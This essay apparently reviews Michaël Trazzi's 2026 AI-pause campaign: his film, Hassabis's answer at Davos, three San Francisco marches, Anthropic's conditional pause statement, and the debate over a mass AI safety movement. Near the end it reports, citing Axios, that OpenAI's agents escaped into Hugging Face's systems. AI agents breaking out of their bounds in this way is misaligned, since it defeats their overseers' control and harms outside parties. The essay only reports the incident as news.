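When Trazzi reported back, the film had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of viewing. It had cost about $5 per hour watched, against $63 for the SB 1047 film. This overstates the difference, because he worked on the newer film unpaid, while the SB 1047 budget included a small salary for him. If he had drawn his TikTok rate of $2,000 a week for the 17 weeks between the end of the strike and the release, the cost would have been about $18 per hour, still less than a third of the earlier film's. But people watched the strike film for less than two minutes per view, compared with seven and a half for the SB 1047 film.

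### Did Hassabis agree to the demand?

Trazzi sees the film's main impact in an interview that Emily Chang of Bloomberg did with Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (Stellar Moments, 2026) dates the interview to January 20, 2026, 12 days after the film's release. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too.

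Hassabis answered, "I think so." The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the rest of his answer from a newsletter by the writer Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always dreamed of the world's best minds taking the final steps to AGI together, in something like CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. He also said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

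Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause, and he wanted agreement between countries as well as companies. Trazzi overstated this when he wrote on LessWrong that Hassabis had finally agreed to pause if everyone else did, because Hassabis had not promised that DeepMind would stop. Still, the statement came close to what Trazzi had asked for, and he had told Samin in September that he thought DeepMind would give in to a demand like this.

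Trazzi's evidence that the film had anything to do with it is the timing and the comments he says many of his friends at DeepMind sent him after the release. He assumes from this that people inside the company watched the film, and that this either put pressure on Hassabis or led to Chang's question. The comments make it likely that some employees saw the film. But his friends were more likely than other employees to watch it, and he doesn't report that any of them raised it with Hassabis.

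Hassabis had also said much of this before. In a March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the presenter Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind might ever have a responsibility to pause, and he replied, "Potentially." He said that close to AGI it might be best to stop pushing performance and have the world's greatest minds study the systems in minute detail, and he called this his dream then too. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later explained that a pause would be useless unless the whole world joined, including China, and that a long one could backfire because chips would keep improving during it. His answer at Davos was more favorable to a pause, so his views may have shifted a little, or he may have found it easier to support a hypothetical pause that everyone else had already agreed to.

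Transformer reports that in Davos he also said a slightly slower pace might be good, that Amodei agreed, and that even Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, suggested AI's rollout might have to slow down to prevent unrest. A film about DeepMind seems unlikely to explain Dimon's remarks.

Wright, who would himself welcome international cooperation, thought Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. The LessWrong commenter had admired the demand for the same reason. A demand that requires no sacrifice is easier to win, but winning it is then weak evidence that anyone felt pressure.

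The film may have influenced Chang's question more than Hassabis's answer. Her hypothetical was very close to Trazzi's demand, which had been in the press since September. But people had argued about a pause for years, and Chang could easily have thought of the question herself. Trazzi offers no evidence that she had seen the film or heard of the strike. Hassabis would probably have given much the same answer without the film or the strike.

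## What did the Stop the AI Race marches ask for, and how were they received?

Trazzi could now cite Hassabis's answer at Davos to the other chief executives. Two months after Davos, he led a march to their San Francisco offices to ask for the same conditional promise, this time with a new group, Stop the AI Race. The group marched three times in 2026.

| | March 21 | July 11 | September 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
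| Day | Saturday | Saturday | Thursday |
| Planned stops | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall |
| Who was supposed to act | Chief executives | Chief executives | The mayor and the Board of Supervisors |
| Trazzi's forecast | About 140 people | About 200 | None |
| Estimates afterwards | Dozens to a couple of hundred | Low hundreds | About two dozen |

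### March: three companies, one promise

On its event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to each commit publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same. Independent auditors would check compliance.

The group based much of its case on Amodei's own remarks. He had wished for another five to ten years and blamed the pace on "geopolitical adversaries" building the same technology. According to the event page, he also told an audience at Davos that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. The group's page for the second march gives a weaker version, in which he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

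The marchers also had a new grievance against Anthropic, which had just removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, as Trazzi (2026) pointed out in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*. He expected the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States. PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First joined the coalition. The speakers included Holly Elmore, David Krueger, Berkeley statistics professor Will Fithian, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

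In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, written for the local station ABC7, Campbell (2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a range of a few dozen to a couple of hundred, and one speaker remembered roughly 150. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, since Campbell's covers only the first stop.

The marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer, and some of their signs were hard for outsiders to follow ("MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER"). The same speaker praised Trazzi's organising and was impressed by how many people who thought AI was likely to kill everyone had come, because most of them had skipped earlier protests. But he noticed that almost everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. Leaflets had brought in very few strangers. A protest can grow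 for a while through friends of friends, but that won't reach the millions of Americans who are uneasy about AI.

Before the march, SFist (2026) wrote that the organisers weren't explicit about what they wanted a pause to accomplish. The complaint was fair, because the event page describes the promise in detail but hardly mentions what would happen once everyone had stopped.

### July: a marching band and thirteen groups

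Stop The AI Race (2026) originally set the second march for late June. It took place on July 11 as The AI Protest, by which time the coalition had grown to 13 groups and Google had replaced xAI on the route. Hassabis was therefore on the list again, although the organisers had been citing his Davos answer as a success. They evidently took that answer as openness to a pause and still wanted the commitment.

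The novelist Robin Sloan joined the march, and in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) he put the crowd in the "low hundreds". He was attracted by a clear demand that the companies could conceivably meet, and wouldn't have come to a march against AI in general. He enjoyed the marching band and wondered who had paid for it.

Sloan also had an answer to SFist's question. He argued that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb existing AI, so the world could use a pause to make sense of it. This is a reason for a long pause even if you doubt that AI will kill anyone, but it doesn't establish when the pause should end.

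Scott Alexander had told his readers to expect a mixed crowd, about half from "our conspiracy", his joking name for the AI safety community, and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. He thought it basically had to work this way. Trazzi quoted him approvingly in the July announcement. To explain why he was holding a new protest, Trazzi also linked to Transformer's article, which had criticised the March one for its narrow appeal.

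Trazzi wanted employees of the AI companies to march as well, and he recommended a supporter's post that tried to calm their fears. The supporter thought a photograph at a legal march was unlikely to cost anyone a job, and noted that California law gives employees some protection, though perhaps not under every contract. To employees who worried about looking like hypocrites, he replied that someone who builds these systems and still wants them slowed is more believable than an outsider. He also suggested that nervous employees find ten colleagues and agree to go only if the others did. The marchers' demand works the same way on a larger scale, and both are attractive because nobody has to act alone. His reassurance about careers is the weakest part of the post because it relies on his guess about how employers would behave.

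### September: an appeal to City Hall

Trazzi announced the third march two days in advance and called it a rapid response. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had argued over the previous week for government intervention to pace frontier development, and that the federal government hadn't responded. He therefore asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city.

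About two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference, that Thursday morning, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a report for the television station KTVU. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) had listed the march for the morning of the conference's last day, so this was almost certainly Trazzi's event. People may have joined at other stops. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a hostile blog post, also describes a small group outside OpenAI and Anthropic but puts it on Friday, probably by mistake. A weekday morning and two days' notice would explain much of the drop in turnout from July.

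The new demand left out the most important part of the one made in March and July, the condition that no company would have to stop unless its competitors did. A pause in San Francisco would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic while Google DeepMind continued in London and the Chinese labs in China, which is the situation Amodei says he can't accept. The two companies could also move the work out of the city. Trazzi's announcement doesn't explain which legal powers the city would use, and President Trump had already signed an executive order against state AI laws, so a city that tried to impose a pause could expect federal opposition.

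Mikhail Samin had told Trazzi a year earlier that only governments could make every company stop. Trazzi had now turned to a city government, which has no authority beyond the city limits. The federal government had shown it could do much more. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted access to finished models but still did not restrict training.

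The best argument for the September demand is probably that local politicians are easier to reach than the White House. An emergency declaration would have made news even if the city could never enforce it.

### Why "we expect" wasn't enough

Trazzi set out his theory of change, the steps by which he expects the protests to work, in reply to a 2026 post about pausing AI by his former guest Katja Grace. The main steps also appear on the group's event page and in his interviews. He expects public pressure to get one chief executive after another to make the conditional promise. Each company would then know that the others are willing, which would make coordination possible. After that, he told Campbell, "I think we can enforce this". Enforcement is the least developed step, since building a way to police a pause is very different from agreeing to one.

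In June, Anthropic came close to making the promise. Philstar (2026) reported that the company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", provided that companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped together under rules that everyone could verify. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, said it would help build systems for verifying this. It wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan thought this kept the spirit of the marchers' demand despite the added conditions.

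Trazzi didn't accept this, and argued on the group's website that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. A competitor deciding whether to stop would have less reason to rely on Anthropic's expectation that it would pause than on a promise, because Anthropic's staff and the public could hold a broken promise against it, while an unmet expectation would only be a bad forecast.

The lack of verification alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's caution. Trazzi's version also required the other labs to stop *credibly*, with auditors, so a firm promise wouldn't have obliged Anthropic to do anything until someone could check that they had stopped. But Anthropic had dropped an earlier written commitment in February. That supports both the view that the public should demand firmer promises and the view that a company's promises aren't worth marching for. The second view is a good argument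 for going to governments.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected that Anthropic was working on the easier problem. In its view, people may well work out how to verify a pause, but getting rival states to commit to the institution that verifies it will be harder. It also warned that an effective pause would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Both objections also apply to Trazzi's plan. A supporter could answer that governments are more likely to start negotiating once their own companies say they would welcome a deal, but this doesn't address the objection about surveillance.

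The demand also sets no date. A company could promise to pause and still hope the pause comes late, when AI can help with safety research. Two days after the July march, Dickens (2026) argued against waiting in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. In Dickens's view, once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people, it will be so profitable that stopping will be far harder. It will also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably more than it speeds up safety work, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. And if one person in a garage can do what once took a team of researchers, inspectors will struggle to catch violations. Dickens conceded one strong argument for waiting, that mass unemployment might finally make the public insist on a pause. In 2024 Trazzi had himself suggested to Elmore that a later pause might achieve more.

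### Should AI safety have a mass movement?

Transformer criticized the March protest on the grounds that a demand as hedged as "pause if everyone else does" limits how many people it can rally. Alex McCoy of Humans First, which had joined the march, told Transformer that conversations about extinction wouldn't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thought jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. A few months later, a crowd in the low hundreds turned out behind nearly the same demand, but the coalition was much broader by then, so McCoy may still have been right about what brought them. Sloan, at least, came because of the demand. Making the pause conditional also lets AI company employees support the march without asking their own employer to lose the race.

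In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 before any of the marches, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Campaigners who had organised around a pause at GPT-4's level, for example, would now be asking for something unworkable. The marchers avoided this problem by not naming a model or an amount of computing power, but they changed their main demand within six months. Leicht thinks such changes tend to split movements, and a bigger movement might have found the change harder.

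His second worry was that, because few people will march over loss of control, organisers would recruit people who are angry about jobs or the environment, and those causes would eventually take over. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition gives organisers some protection, but newcomers may still lose interest in those solutions if they are offered a data-centre ban.

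Leicht also feared that organised protest would make real public support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he thought this happened partly because opposition to the ban was clearly spontaneous. Eastman's headline, which called the panic "manufactured", is the kind of attack Leicht predicted. But a blogger who dislikes AI regulation might have written the same about any protest, and the poor turnout in September makes a well-funded campaign seem less likely.

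The danger of guilt by association became more concrete on April 10, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Transformer reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. Leicht would say that the public won't distinguish between a violent man, a peaceful marcher and a safety researcher. Marchers and researchers do overlap, since Soares and Krueger gave speeches. Transformer argued instead that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no organised outlet. It pointed out that decades of climate activism had produced less violence than one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

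Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab gave Transformer an example of unpopular protest that helped. Insulate Britain infuriated drivers by blocking roads and said it had failed to meet its goals. But it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

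McCoy makes the strongest reply to Leicht, arguing that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another and that organised groups will shape them. Leicht prefers narrow organisations, such as the youth group Encode, which has backed legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such groups can win particular laws without involving the whole field in each dispute, but it is hard to see which of them would ever ask for a worldwide pause.

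Trazzi's own earlier comments raise an objection to his marches, which lasted three or four hours each. In late 2025 he told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, because you don't put pressure on a company with a one-day event but "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". In the same interview, however, he said that the public already agreed with him and needed to hear that they could make their representatives listen. Marches are better suited to that purpose than to putting pressure on a company.

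### Did the companies listen?

Over the summer, some people inside the companies moved closer to the marchers' position. On July 28, 1,134 employees published "Pacing the Frontier", the joint statement that asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI. Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

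The case that the marches contributed rests on timing and similar wording. Anthropic's June statement came 11 weeks after the protest outside its office and took the same conditional form as the protesters' demand, and the employees' letter followed the July march by 17 days. But Amodei had talked about a coordinated pause at Davos, before the first march. Axios attributed the debate inside OpenAI to the rapid gains of its newest models and to the escape of its agents into Hugging Face's systems. Altman called that break-in the first he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported in July. A few hundred protesters outside the office had little influence by comparison, though they may have made it easier for some employees to sign the letter.

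In September the executives clearly influenced Trazzi, rather than the reverse. They called for government action first, and he organised his march in response. He also borrowed the employees' word when he asked San Francisco to enforce a "full pacing" of frontier development.
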